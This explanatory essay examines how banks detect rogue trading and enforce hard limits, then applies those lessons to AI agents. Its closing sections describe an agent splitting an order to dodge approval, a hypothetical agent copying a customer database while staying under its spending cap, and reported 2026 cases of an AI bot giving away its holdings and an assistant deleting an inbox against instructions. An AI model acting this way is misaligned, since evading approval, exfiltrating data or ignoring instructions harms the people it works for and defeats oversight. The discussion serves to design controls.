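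Rough arithmetic supports him. The inspectors counted at least 1,071 false entries by Kerviel over about 31 months, or fewer than two per trading day. If the bank made 300,000 trades a day, about one in 185,000 was a false entry of his. A filter that flagged every false entry and, by mistake, one honest trade in 1,000 would give staff about 300 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, checking them would keep 20 people busy full time. If staff applied the same filter only to cancelled trades, at 5,000 a day, they would get five false alarms a day, but they would miss any false entry that nobody had yet cancelled.

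A filter works best where legitimate entries vary little. Provisions, the corrections that trading assistants make to model prices, rarely exceeded €1m. A same-day alarm set at €50m would therefore have flagged the seven huge provisions that Kerviel's assistant entered, and it would have raised hardly any false alarms.

Mustier still allowed traders to enter "pending" as a counterparty, which he considered part of normal business, but the bank would look at how often this happened in each book and how large the trades were. The bank also began to pool alerts from its different back offices, because Kerviel had moved between products and so between back-office teams. Alexander-Webber, in *Adoboli's rogue trading highlights significant failings at UBS*, likewise blames much of what went wrong at UBS on compliance teams that worked in isolation. Société Générale planned a fraud group of about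 20 people to test whether its systems could resist fraud, and Mustier thought the improvements might cost €50m, about 1 percent of the net loss.

As part of the programme, the bank was moving from passwords to stronger protection such as biometrics, but this addressed a weakness that Kerviel had apparently not exploited. In their final report, the inspectors found no sign that he had used anyone's login without that person's knowledge, although Sawyer repeated the claim that he had used colleagues' passwords. Taking away traders' wide rights to create and delete trades would have hindered him more.

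Explaining profits means splitting each desk's result into its sources, such as client business, fees and market moves, and investigating whatever those sources don't explain. If a desk has a net long position of €20m and the index rises by 1 percent, it should earn about €200,000 from the move. If it reports €2m, control staff have to find out where the other €1.8m came from. FINRA has a simpler version, in which firms should look into any sizeable profit or loss by a trader who is supposed to have no market exposure.

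This check covers only the profits and losses the trader lets into the results, so it could have caught the €25m Kerviel reported from the bank's own trading but not the €1.5bn he hid. Its value also depends on the prices staff use. Allfirst's risk staff took exchange rates from a spreadsheet that drew them from Rusnak's computer. Eugene Ludwig, a former head of the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, investigated the case for Allied Irish Banks and found that an independent feed would have cost $10,000, which Allfirst had decided not to pay.

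### Two weeks away from the desk

Most hidden positions need constant upkeep, because the trader has to replace false trades before anyone confirms them and answer questions before anyone calls an outsider. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (December 1996), issued after the losses at Barings and Daiwa, told banks to take advantage of this. Employees in sensitive jobs, such as trading and wire transfers, should be absent for at least two consecutive weeks. The absence should be long enough for all pending transactions to clear, and a colleague has to do the absent employee's daily work.

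The Federal Reserve also requires banks to block the absent employee's remote access and to stop colleagues from carrying out that employee's instructions. Managers must document any waiver and tell the internal auditors about it. Ludwig found that Rusnak got around a similar leave rule at Allfirst by trading from a laptop during his holidays.

FINRA describes mandatory leave as typically lasting ten consecutive trading days and advises firms to treat repeated requests for exemption as a warning sign. It advises firms without such a rule to find another way to review the trades of anyone who has not taken a long holiday in the past year. Kerviel would have been easy to flag under this guidance, because the head of his unit raised his lack of holidays four times.

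A two-week absence would not have been long enough to expose every false trade that Kerviel entered. A trade with a start date a month away would still have been unconfirmed when he came back, so catching it would have depended on the colleague covering for him asking about it. This is why the Federal Reserve ties the length of the absence to the time pending transactions take to clear, and insists that someone else do the employee's work in the meantime.

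European banks objected that compulsory leave might conflict with national labour laws. CEBS answered that it would also accept a "desk holiday", in which the employee keeps working but has no access to the front office's computer systems.

### What force the guidance has today

None of the three documents is a law. FINRA collected its recommendations from firms and warned that following them does not protect a firm from enforcement. It still lists the notice. The Federal Reserve revised its guidance on 1 October 2025, but only to remove references to reputational risk, so its guidance on the two-week absence still applies to banks.

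CEBS published its *Guidelines on the management of operational risks in market-related activities* on 12 October 2010. They apply to all institutions, although small and simple ones may do less. Ten of their 17 principles cover internal controls. CEBS expected national supervisors to implement the guidelines by 30 June 2011 or explain why not. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has since replaced CEBS. In *Applicability of the Guidelines of the Committee of European Banking Supervisors*, which answers a question about a different set of guidelines, the EBA ruled that CEBS guidelines still apply unless expressly repealed. In 2023 it rejected a question about whether this covered the trading guidelines because it had already answered it.

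### What exposed each case

| Case | Time undetected | Loss | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daiwa, 1995 | About 11 years | $1.1bn | Iguchi confessed in a letter to the bank's president |
| Barings, 1995 | About 2 years and 8 months | £827m | Leeson fled, and colleagues found the account within hours |
| Allfirst, 2002 | About 5 years | $691m | A back-office supervisor insisted on missing confirmations |
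| Société Générale, 2008 | About 2 years and 7 months | €4.9bn, net of hidden profits | Accountants' questions about capital led to a call to the supposed counterparty |
| UBS, 2011 | Almost 3 years | $2.3bn | An accountant questioned Adoboli's trades, and he confessed by e-mail |

Trading limits exposed none of these cases. At Allfirst and Société Générale, staff found that the trader's story was false when they checked with the counterparty instead of relying on his word. The accountants at Société Générale also worked from a copy of the data that Kerviel could not change.

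Barings came closest to a test of compulsory absence, although Leeson's departure was unplanned. He had been there to explain things for more than two and a half years, and his colleagues found account 88888 almost as soon as he left. Iguchi kept his secret through the publicity about Barings and confessed about five months later. Daiwa's managers then hid the losses from American regulators for weeks, and the regulators ended the bank's business in the United States.

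### Have the checks worked?

These checks have not stopped the frauds. Travis Klein, a metals trader at Macquarie's London branch, entered more than 400 fictitious trades between June 2020 and February 2022 to hide his losses. Closing them out cost the bank about $58m. The Financial Conduct Authority, which took over from the FSA, fined Macquarie £13m in November 2024 and found that the bank had already known about some of the weaknesses he used. Klein escaped notice for 20 months even though the guidance was more than ten years old by then. The loss was about a fortieth of the one at UBS, but the checks may not be the reason, since Klein may have traded on a smaller scale.

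In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalized Two Sigma, an investment firm whose computer models choose its trades. Between 2021 and 2023 a researcher had made unauthorized changes to settings in live models, which left some client funds about $165m worse off. The firm repaid them. Staff could write directly to the database that held the settings, a weakness the firm had known about since 2019, according to the Commission. The trades were real and visible, but the settings behind them were no longer the approved ones, and the people who used those settings could alter the record that a reviewer would have trusted.

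We can't learn from these cases how often the checks fail, because nobody counts the attempts that the checks stop. Suppose one bank's staff catch 98 of 100 hidden positions within a week, and another's catch 10 of 12. Each bank then has two scandals, but the first misses 2 percent of the attempts and the second misses 17 percent. A bank that discovers a small false trade may dismiss the trader without telling the public, and a trader who wins the money back and stops may never be found out. Leeson might never have been found out if he had stopped in July 1993, when his hidden account was back in profit. The times in the table also leave out any position that someone is still hiding.

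Searching for more frauds after one is exposed helps a little. After Société Générale discovered Kerviel's fraud, it checked all its equity, bond, currency and commodity trading around the world for his techniques and for warning signs such as untaken holidays and fast-growing profits. It found no similar fraud. That gives some reassurance that no one else was using Kerviel's methods, but a trader with a different method could have passed the search.

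A bank could measure how often its checks fail by planting fictitious trades and counting how many the control staff find. When CEBS proposed regular fraud testing, one respondent warned that invented deals in live systems could themselves create significant risks, and CEBS replied that it did not mean to ask for such tests regularly. If a bank planted 50 trades and staff found them all, they might still be missing 6 percent of such trades, since checks with that failure rate would find all 50 about one time in 22. Staff would also need to be unaware of the test, and the planted trades would have to include tricks that no trader has yet been caught using.

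## Can a limit be enforced before the trade is made?

Confirmations, reconciliations and compulsory leave uncover positions that a bank already holds. When software places the orders, a firm can lose a ruinous amount before anyone has compared the records. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains its Rule 15c3-5, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720m.

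A hard limit deals with this by refusing the order before it reaches the exchange.

### How the check works

Every order from a trader or a program passes through a checking system, which typically does the following:

1. It identifies who sent the order and whether they may trade that product.
2. It compares the order's size and price with set caps. For example, it might refuse any order above €10m, or any price more than 5 percent away from the market.
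3. It compares the order with other recent ones, because a burst of identical orders suggests a fault.
4. It adds the order to existing positions and compares the totals with a credit threshold for the customer and a capital threshold for the whole firm.
5. If the order passes every test, the system sends it to the exchange. If it fails one, the system refuses it and notifies the sender.

The fourth step has to include orders still waiting at the exchange. Suppose a program may hold at most €100m of shares. It holds €70m and has orders for another €20m waiting. A new order for €15m could take the total to €105m, so the system refuses it. A system that counted only completed purchases would get €85m and approve the order. It would also approve any more orders of that size that the program sent before the exchange filled the earlier ones.

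### The American and European rules

Before 2010, some American brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code, without checking them first. By various estimates, this "unfiltered" access accounted for 10 to 38 percent of US share trading. The brokers were legally responsible for these trades, but some relied on the customer's assurance that suitable controls existed.

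Rule 15c3-5 ended the practice. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls "reasonably designed" to stop orders that would exceed a customer's credit threshold or the broker's own capital threshold. The controls must also stop orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", although it may leave some of them to another registered broker that is better placed to run them. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

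The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers firms that trade by algorithm and prescribes the controls in more detail. A firm that gives clients electronic access to an exchange must have sole control over the limits on their orders. It must count every order towards the limits as soon as it sends the order. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on.

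The regulation also requires a kill switch that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. The firm must know which algorithm, trader, desk or client sent each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the rest. Cancelling orders does not undo trades already made, and a faulty program can send new orders. The regulation therefore requires plans for shutting down the program and managing the positions it leaves behind.

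### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital lost more than $460m on 1 August 2012, a year after parts of Rule 15c3-5 began to apply. The broker was involved in about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The main account of the loss is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

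In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On 1 August the setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without the counter, Power Peg kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete.

In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5bn of long positions in 80 stocks and $3.15bn of short positions in 74 others. The net position was only $350m, but the gross position was $6.65bn. The long and short positions gave little protection against each other's losses, because they were in different companies and Knight's own trading had helped to move many of the prices.

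Knight had a limit that should have caught this. Trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order went into a holding account with a gross limit of $2m, and the final position was about 3,300 times that limit. Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so somebody had to notice the excess and act on it. The monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, gave no automatic alerts, lagged when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but it held trades from several sources and they could not quickly tell where the growth was coming from.

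If the position grew evenly, it grew by about $2.5m a second. A $2m limit connected to the router would have stopped its growth almost at once, and even a firm-wide cap of $2bn would have prevented about 70 percent of the position. One of Knight's trading groups already had this kind of control, with strategies that shut down automatically when they reached a set limit on profit or loss.

The router had a price check, but the check did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 of these did. It would also have let through any number of repeated orders at ordinary prices.

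Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system also sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Once the trading had started, Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, and the old Power Peg code then started there too. A kill switch would have helped only if somebody had been authorized and ready to use it before finding the cause.

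Before the incident, Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the new rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without asking what would happen if the router failed. Knight paid a $12m penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### What stopped Citigroup's mistaken order

Citigroup's mistaken order in London on 2 May 2022 is a better case for comparing hard and soft limits, because the office had several hard blocks in place. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks in Britain, both published notices about the order in May 2024.

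A trader wanted to sell $58m of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created an order to sell $444bn of shares in 349 companies. The trader checked the size in only one field, which showed −58,000,000 because a price feed was unavailable and the system had multiplied the number of units by −1 instead of a price. That figure looked right to the trader.

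A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 65 from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once, then clicked "OK" on a second message that correctly gave the remaining value as about $196bn.

| Stage | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the order | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks refused part of it | 58 | $248bn |
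| The trading system could not accept some orders, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading system suspended orders after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders stayed open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Citigroup sold shares before the cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The sales were 0.3 percent of the mistaken order but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48m.

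The hard blocks stopped everything that exceeded them, 56 percent of the order by value, without anyone having to notice the error. The soft blocks stopped nothing, because they left the decision to the person who had made the mistake. The system also suspended orders automatically, and only a different team could release them. These suspensions held back $163bn, so a limit that someone can override may still work well if that person is not the one who placed the order.

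The bank also had much more time to cancel the order because the trader chose a program that spread the sales over the day instead of sending them to the market all at once.

Live monitoring did not catch the error. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders while it called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why the market had fallen. Another team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07, when the risk system showed an unexpected short position of $800m, and cancelled the order at 09:10.

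The London desk had no hard cap on the total value of such an order. The equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, which would have blocked the entire order. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8m and the PRA fined it £33.9m.

### How hard limits fail

A hard limit can block a legitimate order, and it can create the exposure it was meant to prevent if only one side of a matched pair goes through. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move about 3.5m shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20m. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase, so they split it and sent an order for 2m shares with no price limit. By the time they saw the rejected sale, the closing auction was over. The purchase had pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning,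 and Citigroup lost $2.7m.

Firms can avoid such refusals by setting their limits high, but then the limits rarely stop anything. Citigroup's hard block for a single stock was $2bn, while the 291 orders that got past the hard blocks in May 2022 averaged about $670m. Three days after those orders, the bank cut this limit to $250m, and the following week it capped whole orders from the London desk at $4bn, as in New York. A mistaken order for $3bn could still pass that cap. A limit tied to each stock's normal trading volume can be much tighter. Citigroup already had a hard block on orders above 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume, but it did not cover orders that went through the bank's trading algorithms. According to the FCA, the block would have stopped the whole order if it had covered them.

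A temporary increase in a limit can easily become permanent. Citigroup's system suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the bank raised the threshold from 5 percent to 15 percent, and nobody reviewed it until after the mistaken order more than two years later. The system suspended only eight orders that day, worth $2.4bn. The PRA concluded that the old threshold would have significantly reduced the sales. An automatic expiry date would have forced someone to decide whether the higher threshold was still necessary.

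Overrides need similar restrictions. Under the European regulation, a firm may submit a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. Its risk managers must verify the decision and a designated person must authorize it. At Citigroup, internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in equity derivatives changed the maximum size in their quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of these changes were increases, but a limit that traders can raise themselves barely restrains them.

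A limit can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off a check on its order router because another system already performed it. A software bug disabled several other checks at the same time, including one for duplicate orders. In May the router began sending about 600 orders a second for one stock, and it sent more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed before the bank did, because the bug had disabled the check that would have alerted the bank. An independent review found that Citigroup tested its systems one by one and never tested how an order moved through all of them. A bank could find such a fault by regularly sending a test order that the check should refuse.

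### What the check can't see

Checking an order against limits on size, price or number of orders requires mainly information about the orders themselves. Checking it against a position limit also requires the firm's records of what it already holds, and if those are wrong, the check can approve an order that it should refuse.

In the earlier worked example, a fictitious sale of €480m hid most of a €500m position from a net limit of €50m. Even a hard limit would let the trader buy another €25m, because the check would calculate a total of €45m instead of €525m. The check does not catch the fictitious sale, because the trader types it into the bank's books and never sends it to an exchange. A hard version of Société Générale's net limit would likewise have let Kerviel continue, as long as he recorded each false sale before sending the real purchase.

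Late entries have the same effect until they are made. So does missing market data, unless the system refuses orders whose size it can't calculate. At Citigroup, the soft block on the total value of the order produced only a message that it could not find the value, which the trader could override along with the other warnings.

Firms can reduce the problem by calculating positions from records that traders cannot change, such as the checking system's log of orders and the clearing house's data. The European regulation requires firms to reconcile their trading logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing houses, and to do so in real time if those bodies supply the data in real time. This works for trades on an exchange, but a trade agreed privately with another bank may never pass through the check, and the back office still has to ask the other bank whether the trade exists.

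## Does a breach require a wrongful intention?

A pre-trade check blocks any order above the limit, whatever the trader's reason for sending it. Some trading laws also apply regardless of intention. In the United States, for example, it is illegal to hold more than a set quantity of certain commodity futures. Other rules do depend on intention, including the ban on manipulating prices and the criminal laws used to imprison rogue traders.

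### The Hunt family's soybeans

In 1977, US rules limited a person, or a group acting together, to 3 million bushels of soybean futures held as a speculation. By January, the brothers Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, who ran an energy company, each held exactly that much. They had bought nearly identical amounts on nearly identical dates, and an employee prepared statements that combined their holdings. In February and March, Nelson Bunker Hunt ordered more soybean futures in the names of his son and three daughters, using an interest-free transfer from his own account. His brother also helped to finance a son's purchases. By 14 April the family held about 23.7 million bushels, nearly eight times the limit.

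The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, took the family to court. In the leading decision, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nelson Bunker Hunt et al* (1979), the judges of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the family had broken the rule. They also held that the CFTC did not have to prove that the family intended to move prices, or even to exceed the limit. They relied on a Senate report which said that an excessive position can be a violation "regardless of how or when or for what purpose" someone built it. The Hunts also argued that large positions did not cause swings in the soybean price. The judges asked only whether the regulator had reasonable grounds for its limit, so the CFTC did not have to show that the Hunts' positions had done any damage.

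The regulator did have to show that the accounts should be counted together. The family's total could break the rule even if no member exceeded 3 million bushels alone, but the law adds up accounts only if one person controls another's trading or if they trade under an agreement, which may be unspoken. Whether an unspoken agreement exists depends partly on what people were thinking, but the court could infer one from trade dates, money transfers and the combined statements.

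Intention mattered more when the judges considered the remedy. The trial judge had declared the violation but refused to order the Hunts not to repeat it. The majority on appeal reversed that refusal, partly because the misconduct was "systematic and carefully preconceived". Judge Markey agreed that the Hunts had broken the rule but dissented on the order. He pointed out that the family had reported every trade on time, that nobody had charged them with manipulation, and that they might honestly have believed they were innocent.

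A later case separated breach from penalty in the same way. On Friday 11 August 2000, the limit on August pork belly futures at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange was 150 contracts, and the trader Andy Saberi was short 83. The limit would fall to 50 at the close on Monday. That day he sold ten more, which left him with 50 contracts at one broker and 43 at another, each within the new limit on its own. One broker warned him that the exchange would add the accounts together, but he did not try to reduce them. By the time he closed the excess on Tuesday, its value had risen by $54,930.

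In *Saberi v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2007), the Ninth Circuit treated the dispute over whether Saberi had acted intentionally as irrelevant to whether he had broken the rule, though it noted that the criminal version of the offence has a mental element. But his intention helped to justify the $110,000 penalty, which was about twice his gain.

### Why manipulation is harder to prove

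A manipulation case usually depends on the trader's purpose, because anyone who trades in large volumes may move the price. According to the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, the electricity trader Anthony DiPlacido paid more than necessary when buying and accepted less than necessary when selling, with the specific intent to cause artificial prices. Without that intent, such trades may just be bad ones. In the CFTC's *In the Matter of Indiana Farm Bureau Cooperative Association, Inc* (1979), a finding that the price of a corn contract had been artificial was not enough, because the evidence did not show that the cooperative had meant to manipulate it.

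Regulators must usually also prove that the price was artificial. Beville and Rahill (2025), in *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud*, say this requirement often makes such cases extremely difficult, since the price may have reflected genuine supply and demand.

Prosecutors can prove a wrongful intention most easily when the trader has written it down. Neil Phillips, a hedge fund manager, had bought an option that would pay his fund $20m if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand before early January 2018. On 26 December 2017, when most markets were closed for the holidays, he had a banker sell $725m for rand in less than an hour, until the rate touched 12.499, and then told the banker to stop. A defence expert testified that Phillips could have been buying rand for an ordinary reason, to replace the exposure his fund would lose once the option paid out. But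 Phillips had written to the banker that his "aim" was to "trade thru" 12.50, and a jury convicted him of commodities fraud.

In *United States v. Phillips* (2025), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction and held that for this offence the government did not have to prove an artificial price. The Supreme Court declined to hear Phillips's appeal (Lambert 2026, *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*).

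Even an open admission may not be enough to sustain a conviction. Avraham Eisenberg pushed up the price of a cryptocurrency token and borrowed over $100m, almost everything on the platform, against his holdings. Four days later he called this a "highly profitable trading strategy" on Twitter and insisted that it was legal. A jury convicted him, but the judge overturned the verdict in May 2025, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025). His aim was hardly in doubt, but the government had brought the manipulation charges in the wrong district and had not shown that he told the platform anything false.

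### What a limit gives up

Position limits avoid these problems by treating the size of a holding as a proxy for danger. The CFTC's *Position Limits and the Hedge Exemption, Brief Legislative History* cites Herbert Hoover's testimony that a preponderant amount in one person's hands can be used for manipulation. A limit that stops traders from building such a holding also stops them from manipulating the market with it, whatever they intend.

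This also means that a limit prohibits some harmless positions and permits some harmful ones. In a case decided by the CFTC (1987), a trader named Cox had held 1,995,000 bushels of wheat futures, one contract below the limit. The regulator accused him of manipulation rather than a breach of the limit, and lost, partly because it could not prove that he was able to influence prices. If he meant to squeeze the market, the limit only capped the size of the attempt.

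The size of the limit is also somewhat arbitrary. The current limit on soybean futures outside the delivery month is 27,300 contracts of 5,000 bushels each. The Hunts' 23.7 million bushels come to about 4,740 contracts, so the same holding would be legal today unless they kept more than 1,200 contracts into the delivery month.

These figures come from the CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021), a rule adopted in 2020. It extended federal limits from nine farm commodities to 25 commodities, including oil, natural gas and gold. In the delivery month, when a large holder can most easily squeeze people who have promised to deliver, the cap is at most a quarter of the estimated supply available for delivery. The nine farm products also have caps for the rest of the year, generally 10 percent of the first 50,000 open contracts and 2.5 percent of any beyond that. In a market with 200,000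 open contracts, that formula gives a cap of 5,000 + 3,750 = 8,750 contracts.

The rule exempts genuine hedging. Suppose a merchant with 10 million bushels of corn in its silos wants to sell 2,000 corn futures in case the price falls. The delivery-month cap is 1,200, which would leave 4 million bushels unprotected. According to the CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives*, the agency's own summary of the rule, a hedge must meet three tests:

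- It stands in for a transaction that the firm will make later in the physical goods.
- It is an economically appropriate way to reduce the price risks of running the business.
- The risk comes from a possible change in the value of things the firm owns, owes or provides, or expects to.

Purpose matters here, but the regulator can check it against the firm's actual dealings in corn. If a firm suddenly needs a hedge of a kind not already on the CFTC's list, it may exceed the limit first and apply for the exemption within five business days. If the CFTC refuses, the firm has not broken the rules as long as it applied in good faith and reduces the position within a reasonable time. A firm may also be allowed to measure its risk gross instead of net, but not in order to evade the limit.

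CFTC rules also generally require a trader to add together all accounts whose trading they control or in which they own at least 10 percent. There are eight kinds of exception, including one for accounts that an independent manager controls.

### What the rogue traders were convicted of

Exceeding a bank's internal limit is not in itself a crime, because the limit is a private instruction. Otherwise, prosecutors could have brought charges over hundreds of openly reported breaches at JPMorgan. The criminal cases against Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli were therefore about deception and abuse of trust.

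Leeson pleaded guilty in Singapore in 1995 to deceiving Barings' auditors and cheating the exchange, SIMEX, and was sentenced to six and a half years in prison. The Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data into a computer system. In French law, breach of trust means using entrusted property for something other than the agreed purpose, to the owner's detriment. Whether Kerviel had committed it depended partly on his mandate and Société Générale's limits. He could therefore defend himself by claiming that his managers knew what he was doing, but the court rejected that claim.

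Adoboli was convicted of fraud by abuse of position. Someone trusted with another person's financial interests commits this offence by dishonestly abusing that trust, intending to make a gain or to expose the other person to a risk of loss. In 2015 the FSA's successor banned him from regulated financial work because the convictions showed a serious lack of honesty and integrity, not because of the size of his positions.

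### Who has to honour the trade

The bank usually has to honour an unauthorized trade even when a court later convicts the trader. Under the principle of apparent authority, if a bank puts someone on a trading desk and lets them deal in its name, others may assume that the person has a trader's normal authority. A private limit of €50m does not release the bank from a €200m purchase unless the seller knew of the limit or had good reason to be suspicious.

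In the English case *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a company had to pay architects hired by one of its directors. The board had never appointed him managing director, but it knew he was acting as one. The architects could not have seen the company's internal arrangements, and the board could have stopped him.

The rule also stops a bank with weak controls from keeping the unauthorized trades that made money and disowning the rest. The trader's lies do not excuse the bank, since they were mostly told to the bank itself. Société Générale had to close Kerviel's real futures positions at its own expense, and his fictitious sales were not binding on anyone.

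When an AI agent orders goods through a company's account, the supplier is in much the same position as Leeson's counterparties. The legal reasoning is different because software is not a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the order is legally the user's own act and binds the user. The user may still be able to dispute the order if the other side knowingly exploits a mistake.

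In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a case in which a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let a trading program owned by a firm called B2C2 sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to do so. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the judges looked at what the program's author had known and believed. This test is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because nobody writes its decisions in advance.

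Under current terms, the customer rather than the broker bears the loss from an AI agent's unwanted trades. Finder, a financial comparison website, reviewed the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, which all introduced AI trading agents for the public in 2026. Robinhood, for example, does not supervise or audit the agents that customers connect, though its support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. Coinbase lets customers cap an agent's capital and the size of its trades. The American fund that protects brokerage customers covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, but not purchases the customer never wanted.

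The brokers' terms may not settle the question. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives asked the SEC whether a broker's duties still apply when someone else's AI places the trade, and Finder had found no public answer.

### Rules for an AI agent

A company could adopt either kind of rule for its AI agents. It could, for example, forbid an agent to seek power, meaning money, access or influence beyond what its task requires. To enforce that rule, someone would have to find out what the agent was aiming at. Suppose a travel-booking agent asks for a larger budget and a second login. It may need them because the customer has added ten passengers, or it may be collecting resources for some other purpose, and the request would look the same in both cases. The agent's written reasoning could be useful evidence, as Phillips's chats were, but it may leave out what led to the request.

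The company can apply a €5,000 cap to the agent's commitments using only a reliable record of them, without deciding whether software can have intentions.

The cap prevents mistakes better than a rule against seeking power does. In February 2026 an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and sent everything it held, which it said was worth about $250,000. A hard limit of $1,000 per transfer would have stopped this, but a rule against seeking power would not have covered it, since the bot was giving its money away.

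After a breach, the company can do as the courts did with Saberi and first establish from the record that the agent exceeded its limit, then ask about intention to decide how to respond. If an agent commits €6,000 because a website timed out and it sent a €3,000 order twice, the company should repair the ordering software. If the agent split a €6,000 order in two to avoid needing approval, the company should suspend its access and look for other evasions. In both cases the agent should stop at once, because the company owes the money either way.

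The company also has to add its agents' commitments together. Otherwise, twenty agents with limits of €5,000 each can commit €100,000 to one purchase. Shared accounts and instructions are equivalent to the Hunts' combined statements. Copies of the same model that work for unrelated companies are a harder case because they may all act alike without anyone controlling them jointly. The CFTC's tests for common ownership or control would not clearly cover them.

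A spending cap is least effective against an agent that stays below it while preparing harm. Suppose a purchasing agent spends €40 on outside storage and copies the company's customer database there. It has used 0.8 percent of its budget, and the spending record looks normal. A rule about the agent's aims would cover this, but the company could enforce it only if someone noticed the copy and could show what it was for. The company could instead forbid sending customer data outside and enforce that rule from records as easily as the cap. But it would have to think of the act in advance, and an agent may be able to do harm through a series of permitted steps.

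## Do AI agents exceed their authority as traders have?

AI agents have repeatedly exceeded their authority in 2026, but in most of the public cases the agent either made a mistake or went beyond an instruction and somebody noticed within days. Nobody has shown an AI agent hiding a growing position for months, as Leeson and Kerviel did.

The cases differ in whether they involve error, overreach or concealment. An error is an act that does not serve the agent's task, usually because the agent has a figure wrong or has lost an instruction. Citigroup's mistaken $444bn order was a human example. Overreach is pursuing the task in a way the mandate forbids, as Leeson did when he sold options. Concealment is giving the people in charge a false record or report.

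### Errors in plain view

The bot Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger about $250,000 by mistake instead of a small tip. Its developer, Nik Pash, gave it a wallet with $50,000 of the cryptocurrency SOL on 20 February and told it to turn the money into $1m, according to ForkLog. Finder reports that he also told it to "make no mistakes". Strangers then created a token with the bot's name and gave it 5 percent of the supply. Two days later, someone on X asked the bot for 4 SOL, about $300, to pay for medical treatment, and it sent all of its tokens instead.

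According to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*, Pash blamed a technical fault that reset the bot's session and made it lose track of what it owned. The bot therefore had a wrong record of its own position, as Société Générale did with Kerviel, but nobody had falsified the bot's record. Nobody had to uncover the loss, because the bot announced it on X. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the tokens at $441,000. Both that figure and DEXTools' $250,000 are rough estimates, because the token was only days old.

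In another error that month, the AI assistant OpenClaw started deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, although she had told it to confirm with her before acting. She stopped it by switching off her computer. According to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases by a British accountancy body, Yue explained that she had tried the agent on a small test inbox, and that her real one was so large that the agent lost the instruction.

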